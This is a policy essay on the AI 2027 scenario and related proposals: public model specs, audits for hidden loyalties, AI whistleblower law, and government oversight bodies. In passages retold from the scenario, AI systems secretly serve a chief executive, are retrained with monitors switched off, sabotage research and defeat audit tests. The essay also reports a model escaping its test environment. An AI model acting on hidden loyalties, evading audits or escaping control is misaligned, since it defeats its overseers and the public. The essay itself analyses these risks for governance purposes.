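In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the people in charge of OpenBrain realise that an aligned AI will follow human orders, but that the spec is vague about whose. The wording seems to imply a chain of command with the company's leaders at the top. The President, for example, could exploit this vagueness openly by arguing that the commander-in-chief should command military AI systems. A few executives and security staff could exploit it covertly by training the AI to be secretly loyal to them while still appearing to obey the company and the government.

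If the spec openly tells the AI to follow the chief executive's orders, the chief executive can order it to make the next generation of AIs secretly obedient to him. AI 2027 says this would probably not be illegal, so training the AI to obey the law might not prevent it.

Many of the team's wargames end in a struggle for control of superintelligence, and in some the outcome has depended on the details of the spec. *Make The Prompt Public* compares two possible rules. Under one, the AI always follows the chief executive, even against its usual ethics. Under the other, it follows the company on business matters, through normal procedures, and never when the order is unethical or illegal. If the rules were published early enough, almost anyone could see the danger in the first one.

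Kastner (2025) described the covert version on the AI Futures Project's blog, in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. By July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has a private copy of Agent-3 that never refuses requests and keeps no logs. On the pretext of hunting for spies, he gets a few submissive employees to give him the access he lacks. With the monitors switched off, his copies of Agent-3 retrain the company's models on corrupted data. Agent-4 then appears to follow the spec but serves him, and passes this loyalty on to Agent-5. When suspicious rivals have their own AI systems audit Agent-5, it recognises the tests and defeats them. The chief executive ends up ruling from behind a powerless president.

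A public spec would not have stopped the chief executive, because he corrupted the training and left the document alone. Kastner also describes a variant in which a public spec might have stopped him. Current specs are long and vague about how to settle conflicts between rules, so the chief executive could edit the internal version until the conflicts resolve in his favour, and show the public a summary that omits the edits. The authors therefore need companies to publish the spec itself.

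Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over. Kastner's story, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, assumes that alignment works well enough to instil a loyalty while tests remain too weak to find it, and he admits that these assumptions are in tension. It also assumes that one company is far ahead. A commenter on the LessWrong copy guessed, without much confidence, that subtle political manipulation by a loyal AI would raise the odds of success at most tenfold, and that the odds start out too low for this to make success likely. Kastner says that a chief executive may be deterred because he cannot inspect the AI's goals either, and so cannot tell an AI that is loyal to him from one that is using him.

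The AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* proposes red-teaming the public spec and system prompt, which means having people deliberately look for ways that someone could use the rules to stage a coup. Companies would also log and monitor every query from a chief executive or the President. Kastner would require powerful internal models to follow the spec as well, which would rule out the unrestricted assistant in his story. He wants tamper-proof oversight of everyone at the company in place by the time AI systems can hide their goals and align their successors.

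In the slowdown ending, the whole Oversight Committee must also approve any change to the spec, and the AI systems may not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future systems. Every member can read the logs of all conversations with the models, which stops members from secretly getting superhuman campaign advice during the 2028 election. But only the members, their staff and their AI assistants can see the logs, so this access protects members from one another but doesn't protect everyone else if the members agree to keep power.

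### What companies publish now

OpenAI has put its spec in the public domain and keeps the source text in a public repository, where outsiders can follow the changes. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update on 18 August. The spec ranks instructions in five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in conversation, but a user can easily change a guideline about tone.

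This is clearer than OpenBrain's chain of command, and it makes a text the highest authority instead of a person. OpenAI still writes the text. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and OpenAI says that staff from many departments approve the final version. That resembles the scenario's committee sign-off, except that all the approvers work for OpenAI.

OpenAI also says that the spec does not cover "every internal policy distinction", though it calls the document fully consistent with the behaviour it intends. An OpenAI researcher had privately assured a commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the public spec was the full and final one, and the commenter had asked the company to make that official and commit to keeping it true. OpenAI's statement is a weaker promise, because it allows unpublished rules that don't contradict the public ones.

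Anthropic publishes *Claude's Constitution*, which relies more on the model's judgement than OpenAI's spec does. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, assessed an earlier version in *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (November 2025). It criticised Anthropic for making no public commitment to share updates. It also objected that Claude decides how to balance competing principles, so the document does not settle what Claude should do when they conflict. OpenAI's spec is easier to check a model against because it includes examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers.

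The programmer Simon Willison, who tracks system prompts on his blog, wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat products (Willison, 2026). Its archive goes back to July 2024, so he could compare the prompts for successive versions of Claude. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity, but users can't readily check this without the prompts. When OpenAI changed a personality prompt in January 2026, its release notes described the more conversational tone it wanted but did not include the new wording.

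xAI's record is mixed. In July 2025 Grok 4, when someone asked for its opinion, was searching for what Musk had said on the subject. xAI changed the prompt and posted the change publicly, where Willison found a new line telling Grok to rely on its own independent analysis. That is how the AI Futures Project hopes publication will work. In the same month, though, Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, passed on a user's report that xAI's $300-a-month version refused to disclose its instructions. Willison's count of April 2026 leaves xAI out altogether, despite its promise.

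The published rules fit ordinary products best. Anthropic said in January 2026 that it had written the constitution for its mainline, general-access models, and that some of its specialised models did not fully fit it. OpenAI says in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its "red-line" principles, such as never helping with severe harms, apply to all deployments, but its promise about system messages covers only its own products. That promise would not cover a prompt that a government agency writes for itself. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a cybersecurity model for approved defenders, which presumably has to accept some requests that ChatGPT would refuse. The rules for a public product also reveal little about an unrestricted copy that a company keeps for internal use, the kind of model Kastner's chief executive used.

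### Do models follow their specs?

Even a complete and honest spec only describes what the company wants. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain cannot look inside its models, and a footnote lists three possibilities it cannot rule out when a model seems obedient. The model may be following the spec temporarily, as a means to some other goal. It may only be trying to look as if it follows the spec. Or it may have learned the spec properly for familiar situations but behave differently in unfamiliar ones.

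Researchers have started to measure how well models' answers follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The method splits each developer's document into statements, generates test prompts for each and has language models judge the answers. Anthropic's models did best overall, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84% on Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's models tended to do better at avoiding judgemental refusals and presenting varied political opinions.

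OpenAI published its own test in March 2026, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Guo and Wolfe selected 225 important clauses from the spec and, with help from AI models, wrote 596 short conversations to test them. In one, a developer has told the model to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three, so the model should write only one. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the spec and a short note on what counts as compliance. An answer passes if its median grade is 6 or 7.

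| Model | Answers that complied with the spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The best model still failed about one test in nine. Some of the improvement comes from judging old models by rules OpenAI wrote after training them, though Guo and Wolfe believe most of it is real. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since a lapse in style counts as much as a dangerous answer. The top-scoring model also graded the tests, which may have raised its score, although people had labelled hypothetical answers and checked the grading notes against them.

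For the authors' purposes, the choice of questions is a bigger limitation. The 596 prompts cover 225 clauses, so each clause gets fewer than three tests on average. The prompts are simple, everyday requests with no tricks, and leave out images and tasks in which the model acts on its own. A test like this can catch a model that forgets its instructions, but is unlikely to catch one that behaves well until a particular person asks for help with a coup.

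OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the spec. It usually writes the spec up to three months ahead of what the models do, and no training can cover every situation. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, or produce the right answers for unintended reasons, so that the model acts differently in new situations. The *AI 2027* authors fear something very close to this last problem, and a high compliance score is no evidence against it.

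Outsiders also cannot count on finding a loyalty that someone has deliberately planted in a model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that audits limited to a model's outward behaviour can miss one.

### How could anyone check for hidden instructions?

A published system prompt is easier to check than published training rules, because outsiders have often tricked chatbots into revealing their prompts and can compare the results with the published version. A model may misquote its prompt, as Grok perhaps did, but a company would struggle to explain repeated mismatches.

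To deter companies from publishing a false spec, *Make The Prompt Public* relies mainly on ordinary corporate law. Carmakers could lie about emissions and food companies about calories, but most don't, because regulators, investors and journalists punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence. If a chief executive published one spec and had the alignment team train on another, a member of the team could report it, and the company would face charges of securities fraud at least.

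This argument is good when people do the training. Kastner's story, published a few months later on the same blog, shows how it could fail. His chief executive never tells the alignment team about the second set of goals, because copies of Agent-3 do the work. The few employees who help him think they are helping to catch spies. As AI takes over more of the research, the stakes rise and fewer people can notice the lie, so the legal deterrent gets weaker.

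The essay also considers a chief executive who waits until he controls a superintelligence and then rewrites the spec overnight. It expresses the hope that a well-aligned system would refuse, since its old spec required it to behave ethically and follow the law. That depends on whether the earlier training worked, which nobody can yet confirm, and whether the old spec had the right rules about who may change it. Outsiders could at least check those rules in advance if the spec were public.

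Some proposals go further than publishing the rules and would make the training itself public. A METR employee argued in *Total research transparency would be nice*, a response to Plan A, that if companies published how they train their models, they would find it much harder to slip secret loyalties into systems that governments and armies depend on. The employee called this "a very tall order", because companies would give up enormously valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China, and thought a more limited system of outside auditors was likelier. The Plan A authors considered letting companies redact their research but preferred full openness in *AI 2040 transparency plan*, partly because redactions would leave the public less able to judge safety cases.

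An auditor would need to confirm that the company trained the model on the published spec, look for other training data that pulled it in a different direction, and check that the model in use is the one that came out of that training. Logs that the chief executive cannot switch off would make this easier. Such an audit could expose Kastner's conspirator, but it would have found nothing wrong with the original Agent-4, which came out misaligned even though OpenBrain trained it on its real spec and no conspirator was involved.

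## How would employees who report dangers be protected?

A company's own employees are the most likely to notice if it hides a capability, trains a model on rules other than the ones it published, or leaves the worst evidence out of a safety case. Kokotajlo and Ball therefore made whistleblower protection the fourth measure in their op-ed. Kokotajlo had already learned at OpenAI what employees could lose by speaking up.

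### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits AI poorly

Most American whistleblower law protects people who report violations of the law. California's general statute, for example, forbids employers to punish employees who tell the authorities about something they reasonably believe is illegal. But it may be legal to train a model that deceives its developers or could help someone build a biological weapon. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, the California statute also leaves out contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangers.

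*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal whistleblower protections differ between government and private-sector employees. Government employees may report a "substantial and specific" danger even if it breaks no law. Private-sector employees depend on separate statutes, each covering a particular kind of wrongdoing. Congress wrote some of the best-known statutes for the financial industry after the Enron scandal and the 2008 financial crisis.

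Sayidali and colleagues give a recent example of the gap in legal protection. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

### Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, after about two years there. His exit papers included a secret non-disparagement clause, which would have barred him from criticising the company. If he refused to sign, he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. Some people told him to sign and criticise the company anyway, saying it would not dare to sue. He told The Cognitive Revolution that being legally in the clear mattered to him, partly because he feared a lawsuit and partly because he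 wanted to be someone who obeys the law.

He refused to sign, which left him free to reveal the clause. The press coverage was much angrier than he had expected. OpenAI changed its exit terms and let him keep the equity, though no law required it to.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help, because many of the risks they feared were still legal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements, set up an anonymous reporting process, tolerate open criticism, and promise not to retaliate against employees who took their concerns outside the company after internal processes failed. The National Law Review later linked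 this last request to the whistleblower clauses in SB 1047. Two weeks after the letter was published, *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for legislators, opened with a quotation from the letter.

### What the op-ed endorsed

Kokotajlo and Ball wrote in Time that the whistleblower clauses in the last version of SB 1047 were "reasonably close to the ideal" and proposed them as a starting point.

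*SB 1047* defined "employee" to include corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm (roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage). These people could go to California's attorney general or labor commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the bill's safety rules. They could also report a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law".

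The developer could not use an employment contract to block such a report, or punish anyone for making it. An employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for an injunction. The attorney general could sue for damages and for a penalty under the Labor Code, which LawAI puts at up to $10,000 per violation. The attorney general could also publish the complaint if doing so served the public interest, after removing confidential or dangerous details. Employees would have an anonymous internal channel and get monthly updates on their reports.

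In the podcast interview, Kokotajlo said that whistleblowers might still be fired, but that it mattered more whether they were breaking the law. He particularly liked the idea of an anonymous hotline to a government body with technical expertise, such as the AI Safety Institute. An employee who thought the company was only superficially fixing a model's dishonesty could ask the officials for a second opinion. Employees could also report broken promises. As an example, he said that OpenAI had violated its own review procedure with an early release of GPT-4 in India and had not told anyone, although the model was not dangerous.

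SB 1047 would have protected only reports made to officials or inside the company. It would not have covered Kokotajlo's own statements to the public, or the uncensored public criticism of safety cases that he proposed in 2025.

### The leak in *AI 2027*

The whistleblower who leaks the Agent-4 memo in October 2027 has only the safety team's list of warning signs, not proof that the model is misaligned. The *New York Times* story also reports test results that show extreme abilities in bioweapons and persuasion.

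By this point in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has got rid of many of the people who might have spoken up earlier. In May 2027, its Defense Department contract requires everyone working on its models to get a security clearance within two months. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect politics and "AI safety sympathizers", the last because they might blow the whistle. In August, the government wiretaps the remaining employees to catch spies.

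AI 2027 does not explain why the leaker goes to the press, but most other routes look unpromising. The safety team has already argued its case to OpenBrain's leaders, who hesitate. The White House knows about the project and is determined to win the race. OpenBrain promised Britain's AI Safety Institute access to models before deployment, but it applies that promise only to external deployment. The British have had limited access to Agent-3 since August, and they learn only after the leak that it is obsolete. Congress might have listened, since it issues subpoenas as soon as the story appears.

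The clauses that Kokotajlo and Ball endorsed would remove some of these obstacles. A member of the safety team could take the memo to California's attorney general, who does not work for the President, and no confidentiality agreement could forbid it. The team would not have to show that OpenBrain had broken a law. But the clauses would not protect an employee who leaked to a newspaper. They would also do little for the people dismissed in May, because a ban on retaliation protects employees who have already made a report, and OpenBrain fires people for reports they might make later.

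Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, raised this problem with Kokotajlo and Ball in 2024. Ball replied that perhaps 250 people at these companies really matter, and he was betting that many of them had high integrity and were indispensable to their employers. Kokotajlo agreed that the companies might push out everyone who would speak, but he still thought the protections were worth having. AI 2027 describes how automation could end the companies' dependence on these employees. In its scenario, OpenBrain's AI systems do so much of the work by May 2027 that losing the staff is "only somewhat costly".

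### What the law protects now

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and the general statute it extends | All employees for violations of law; only "covered employees" for legal dangers | Violations of law; dangers from a "catastrophic risk" | Attorney general, federal authorities, people in the company with authority over the problem | Injunctions, legal fees, fine of up to $10,000 |
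| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| EU whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of that Act | Employees, contractors and others with a working relationship; relatives also get protection | Breaches of EU law | The company, the authorities and, in some emergencies, the public | Penalties set by each country; the employer must justify its treatment of the whistleblower |
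| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

New York's new law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower clause, so employees there rely on general whistleblower law.

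SB 53 is the closest enacted law to what the op-ed proposed, but it is narrower than SB 1047. A "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this could cover a large share of a company's staff or only part of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide which. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An employee who expected 49 deaths could not rely on this clause, whereas New York's law covers serious danger to even one person.

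SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident fits Agent-4 well. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers must report these incidents to the state within 15 days. If OpenBrain failed to do so, any employee with reasonable cause to believe it had broken this rule could report the violation. The company would probably answer that its evidence did not show deception.

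The fines will not deter a large company. SB 53 applies its heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company with that revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. A lawsuit could cost much more. LawAI expects successful whistleblowers to get damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law's lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts litigation over what relief is available.

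The federal bill would fill several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would cover contractors, set no minimum number of deaths that a reported danger must threaten, and let people report to any member of Congress, who would have been the most likely to help in the scenario. Employees could not sign away these rights or be forced into private arbitration first. But they would have to complain to the Labor Department and wait up to 180 days before suing. Someone dismissed over the Agent-4 memo in October 2027 might have to wait until April 2028, the month superintelligence arrives in the slowdown ending.

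The bill has support but has made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had endorsed it. Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed that it was still in its first committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Neither version was law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

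Members of Congress kept proposing related measures in the autumn. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced an October bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. In late November, Newsroom America listed a bill due on the House floor that would expand protections for contractors. That bill could matter to AI companies with government contracts.

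### Cases so far

The known disputes are about why a company dismissed someone. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her firing was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation.

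In June, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued the company in a California state court. He claims that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok, including its safety and discriminatory bias (Law360, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). He says the company's leaders targeted him for trying to put guardrails on Grok's development (Dunya News, *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, 2026).

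SB 53 makes such disputes easier for employees to win. Under the section reproduced by FindLaw, an employee only has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. But employees who report chatbot bias or most dangers to children would usually have to allege a violation of law to be protected, because those concerns are not catastrophic risks.

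There are no public figures on how many people have used SB 53's reporting channels. The law exempts employees' reports from California's Public Records Act, and the attorney general's yearly anonymised summaries don't begin until 2027.

### Trade secrets, classified work and false alarms

An employee often cannot support a technical warning without revealing how a model works. Ball thought this unavoidable, so he wanted employees to take their evidence privately to a government body, with no protection for publishing a company's intellectual property. Kokotajlo agreed. His later proposal about safety cases is compatible with this restriction as long as employees criticise only what the company has published. That limit is a problem when the company has removed the important evidence. An employee who knew about the examples that Anthropic left out of its public risk report could have said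 that the report overstated how well the monitoring worked, but could not have explained why without disclosing them.

Employees who do classified work are harder to protect. The federal bill protects only "lawful" acts and sets out no procedure for classified information, so an engineer on a secret military project could not safely give the details to just any member of Congress. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activities from its definition of catastrophic risk. OpenBrain is working under a Defense Department contract by the time the memo appears, so it could use either limit against the leaker. A better bill would name recipients with the necessary clearances, such as the congressional intelligence committees.

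Employees will sometimes be wrong, and a false alarm in a newspaper could move markets or provoke a foreign government. A false alarm reported privately to an official does much less harm, because the official can look into it and drop it. This is a good reason to protect reports to officials more strongly than leaks. It is a weaker reason to set a threshold as high as SB 53's, since employees can seldom calculate how many people a new kind of model might kill. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will deter them from reporting. It also found that employees may use the internal channel in good faith and still not be protected from retaliation, because that protection also requires reasonable cause for their belief.

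### Would protection change anything?

Kokotajlo is confident that many employees would speak to the government if the law clearly allowed it, but he offers no data. He and the other signatories of the open letter spoke without such protection, so their example is weak evidence of what colleagues who stayed silent would do. Some of those colleagues may fear things that no statute can prevent, such as losing friends or never working in the industry again. Companies can also often work out who sent an anonymous report, particularly if only a few people knew the facts, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying.

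Protecting employees also helps only if they learn of the danger. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 finds the signs of sabotage and reports them to the alignment researchers, who write the memo. If Agent-3 had missed the signs or not reported them, the researchers might have had nothing to leak.

It is also unclear who could judge a technical warning or act on it. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports, lacks clear powers to make them change course. LawAI wants both state offices to get specialist help. Without it, a lawyer in the attorney general's office would have to decide whether Agent-4 was sabotaging its work because it did better when random noise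 was added.

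## Which government bodies should watch the companies?

An employee's warning helps only if someone in government can understand it and act on it. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee can act because it jointly manages the leading company, but the authors depict this committee without recommending it. They and their colleagues have since proposed that a congressional committee investigate the companies and that the executive branch hire people who can test models and check safety arguments.

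### The Oversight Committee in the scenario

The White House creates the committee in October 2027, after the leak about Agent-4. It expands the defence contract that OpenBrain has had since 2026 to put several officials alongside the company's leaders. Officials fear that the AI is misaligned, that OpenBrain has become too powerful and that people will lose their jobs. They consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust but drop the idea when employees protest. They then tell the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control and now has the oversight it needed.

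The committee begins as a management board for one company. In the slowdown ending, it grows in November 2027, when OpenBrain absorbs its American rivals. It then has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee controls the spec, and its formal orders to the AI systems override those of any one leader. Members can read logs of everyone's use of the models except consumers'.

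By 2028 the committee is deciding matters that affect the whole country. In March it discusses how much campaign advice its AI may give and decides on equal access for both major parties, partly because members fear that someone would otherwise blow the whistle. In May the public gets its first superhuman model, which has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. When voters ask in September who controls the AI systems, the Vice President speaks vaguely of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to control them, but the Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow, and most voters accept this.

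All this happens in the ending where things go well. The 2028 election is mostly fair, but only because enough committee members vote to keep it that way. In an appendix, the authors say they don't expect the arrangement to last, because people would eventually realise how much power the committee had and demand it back. The committee would then have to give up its power or use its AI to undermine democracy.

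Some committee members might keep power because they have no scruples about it. Others might fear that superintelligent investigators would uncover their past crimes. Their AI could also offer them a plan that was very unlikely to fail and perhaps bloodless. But a member who wanted to restore democratic control could alert Congress or the press. If the committee were split, the AI systems would not all serve one side and Congress could have real influence, though it could do little if the committee agreed to keep power. The authors think the committee would probably settle this struggle in 2028, before outsiders knew about it.

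### A committee of Congress

Marsh made the main alternative proposal in his late 2025 guest post about the following two or three years. He thought only a handful of people in the three branches of the federal government understood what was happening in AI. He wanted Congress to set up a Joint Select Committee on AGI, made up of the best-informed members of the House and Senate. For about two years, it would investigate what the companies are doing, whether an intelligence explosion is possible and how the country should prepare. It could hold hearings, subpoena company leaders, obtain confidential information and hire its own specialist staff.

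The obvious existing committees to oversee the companies are the Senate's committee on commerce, science and transportation and the House's committee on science, space and technology. Marsh considers them too large and overburdened. Neither has a subcommittee devoted to AI, and few of their members know enough about AGI. AGI also affects the work of every other committee. Congress can't easily discuss classified or confidential information on the open floor, so he wants a small group that can discuss it privately.

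Marsh favours Congress partly because it has many members, with different skills, ideologies and values. *AI 2027* makes a similar argument about the Oversight Committee: a larger group is more likely to include a meaningful number of people who care about outsiders. Marsh also expects Congress to be more stable than the executive branch, whose priorities and competence can change with each administration.

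These arguments work better for Congress as a whole than for the committee he proposes. A small select committee might have no more members than the Oversight Committee, and it would last only two years. It would be safer mainly because voters choose its members and because it could learn a company's secrets without gaining command of the company's AI.

A committee like this would have helped in the scenario, where Congress issues subpoenas only after newspapers report on Agent-4. It could have asked in August what OpenBrain's best model could do, and questioned the safety team in a closed session in September. Whistleblowers could also have brought it classified evidence, if its members and staff had the right clearances.

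But the committee could not have ordered OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4. Congress would have to pass a law to do that, and Marsh admits that Congress moves very slowly. Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so OpenBrain would have time for about eight years' worth even if a bill passed in two months. The committee would have to do most of its useful work before the crisis, by drafting legislation and explaining the problem to other members. A two-year committee created when the new Congress takes office in January 2027 would cover the period in which the scenario's AI systems go from Agent-2 to superintelligence.

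### Technical staff for the executive branch

Marsh also wants the executive branch to hire people who understand AI. He thinks they would be most useful in the White House, which develops strategy, and in the Commerce Department, which carries out much of it. Commerce includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and the bureau that administers export controls on chips.

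The government already has legal powers to hire quickly. It could use the Defense Production Act to set up a reserve corps of AI experts, appoint consultants directly, borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, or create a civilian advisory board. Marsh would put the best recruits in small teams with a wide remit. He thinks giving them narrow jobs under managers who know little about AI would be foolish and would deter good candidates from applying.

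He expects several difficulties. The government pays much less than AI companies and often less than nonprofits. An administration may hire only people who share its politics or its exact views on AI, which would make its analysis worse. Some self-described experts on AI strategy don't believe superintelligence is possible, while others want to build it whether or not it is aligned, or mainly want power for themselves.

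Marsh suggests recruiting from industry, nonprofits and academia, and borrowing people whose employers keep paying most of their salary. Borrowing people would get around low government pay. But if the employer is an AI company or depends on one for money, the arrangement could create a conflict of interest, because an expert who plans to return has a reason not to upset the employer.

He also considers whether hiring experts could do more harm than good, by helping bad regulation pass or helping the executive branch take control of the AI industry. He thinks this is a minor drawback, because the United States is "structurally fairly coup-resistant" and much of the danger comes from company leaders acting in secret. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* gives some reason to worry more. In it, the President merges the leading companies, whose leaders cooperate and get positions in the new organisation,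 so government and corporate power grow together.

The Pentagon, at least, is short of staff to oversee AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported on a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

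Kokotajlo made a similar recommendation in July 2026, in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He wants the government to recruit AI experts and form agencies that can run their own tests, judge safety cases and forecast where AI is heading. Companies would tell government auditors more about training than they tell the public, so the auditors could look for secret agendas and hidden biases.

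### Doubts about a Manhattan Project for AI

Some people want the government to build AGI itself. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Marsh lists this among the policies he is unsure about. A single national project could end the race between American companies, but it could also concentrate power dangerously. He also thinks governments are typically much less competent than private firms, and he is not optimistic that a project run by the United States alone would solve alignment, especially if its leaders didn't prioritise it.

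*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how to make a government AGI project safer, but takes no position on whether the government should start one. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of an AI system's permissions. Staff could call an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The scenario's Oversight Committee has comparable power, but a contract creates it and its members are executives and politicians. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A complained that the plan leaves out a government takeover of the companies. The reader thought candidates might promise a takeover because it sounds simple and many voters dislike AI companies.

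### What exists in 2026

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to have an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, a name that sounds close to what Marsh wants. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it, and DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the second-in-command of each military service would also have a seat. The committee must forecast the path to AGI, assess what adversaries are doing, and write policies for how the Pentagon adopts and controls advanced AI.

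In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) doubt that the committee will achieve much without pressure from Congress. It has no dedicated staff or budget, and has to meet only once every three months. Depending on when it started, it might meet just three or four times before its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. By 30 June 2026, no public document showed whether it had met or even existed, though the Pentagon didn't have to announce this. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing in March. The committee is due to close at the end of December 2027, the month superintelligence arrives in the scenario's race ending.

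A reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog called the committee "tentatively promising" but said it should ideally bring in many outside experts. Adding experts would not change the committee's mandate, which concerns how the military and its adversaries use AI.

The same act orders another Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models the department uses. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, the team only has to assess systems with at least 500 users a year, and can leave out systems still in research and testing. The most powerful system might have only a few users. The first assessments are not due until January 2028.

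CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has closer ties to the frontier companies. Kokotajlo and Ball wanted the institute to announce new capabilities and hear employees' concerns. TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to share models with it, and that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to reviews before release. The government announced in May that companies would share unreleased models, but the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website by early June, according to Style Magazine's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*.

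On 2 June the President signed an order that extended this voluntary approach. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with certain advanced models before sharing them with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes a classified process for testing the models' cyber abilities and says the framework could become a basis for stronger oversight. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) stresses that companies still don't have to share information about their latest models. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley supported the order but wanted a law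 to make such reviews mandatory.

Even a mandatory 30-day review would miss the period that worries Kokotajlo most, because the review is timed to a model's release. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 internally and never sells it, so a review before release would never begin.

| Body | Status | Power over companies | Staff | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Committee | Fictional | Manages the leading company and approves changes to its spec | Members' staff and AI assistants | Full |
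| Joint Select Committee on AGI | Proposed by Marsh | Hearings and subpoenas | Its own AGI specialists | Can demand confidential information; Marsh does not propose that it test models |
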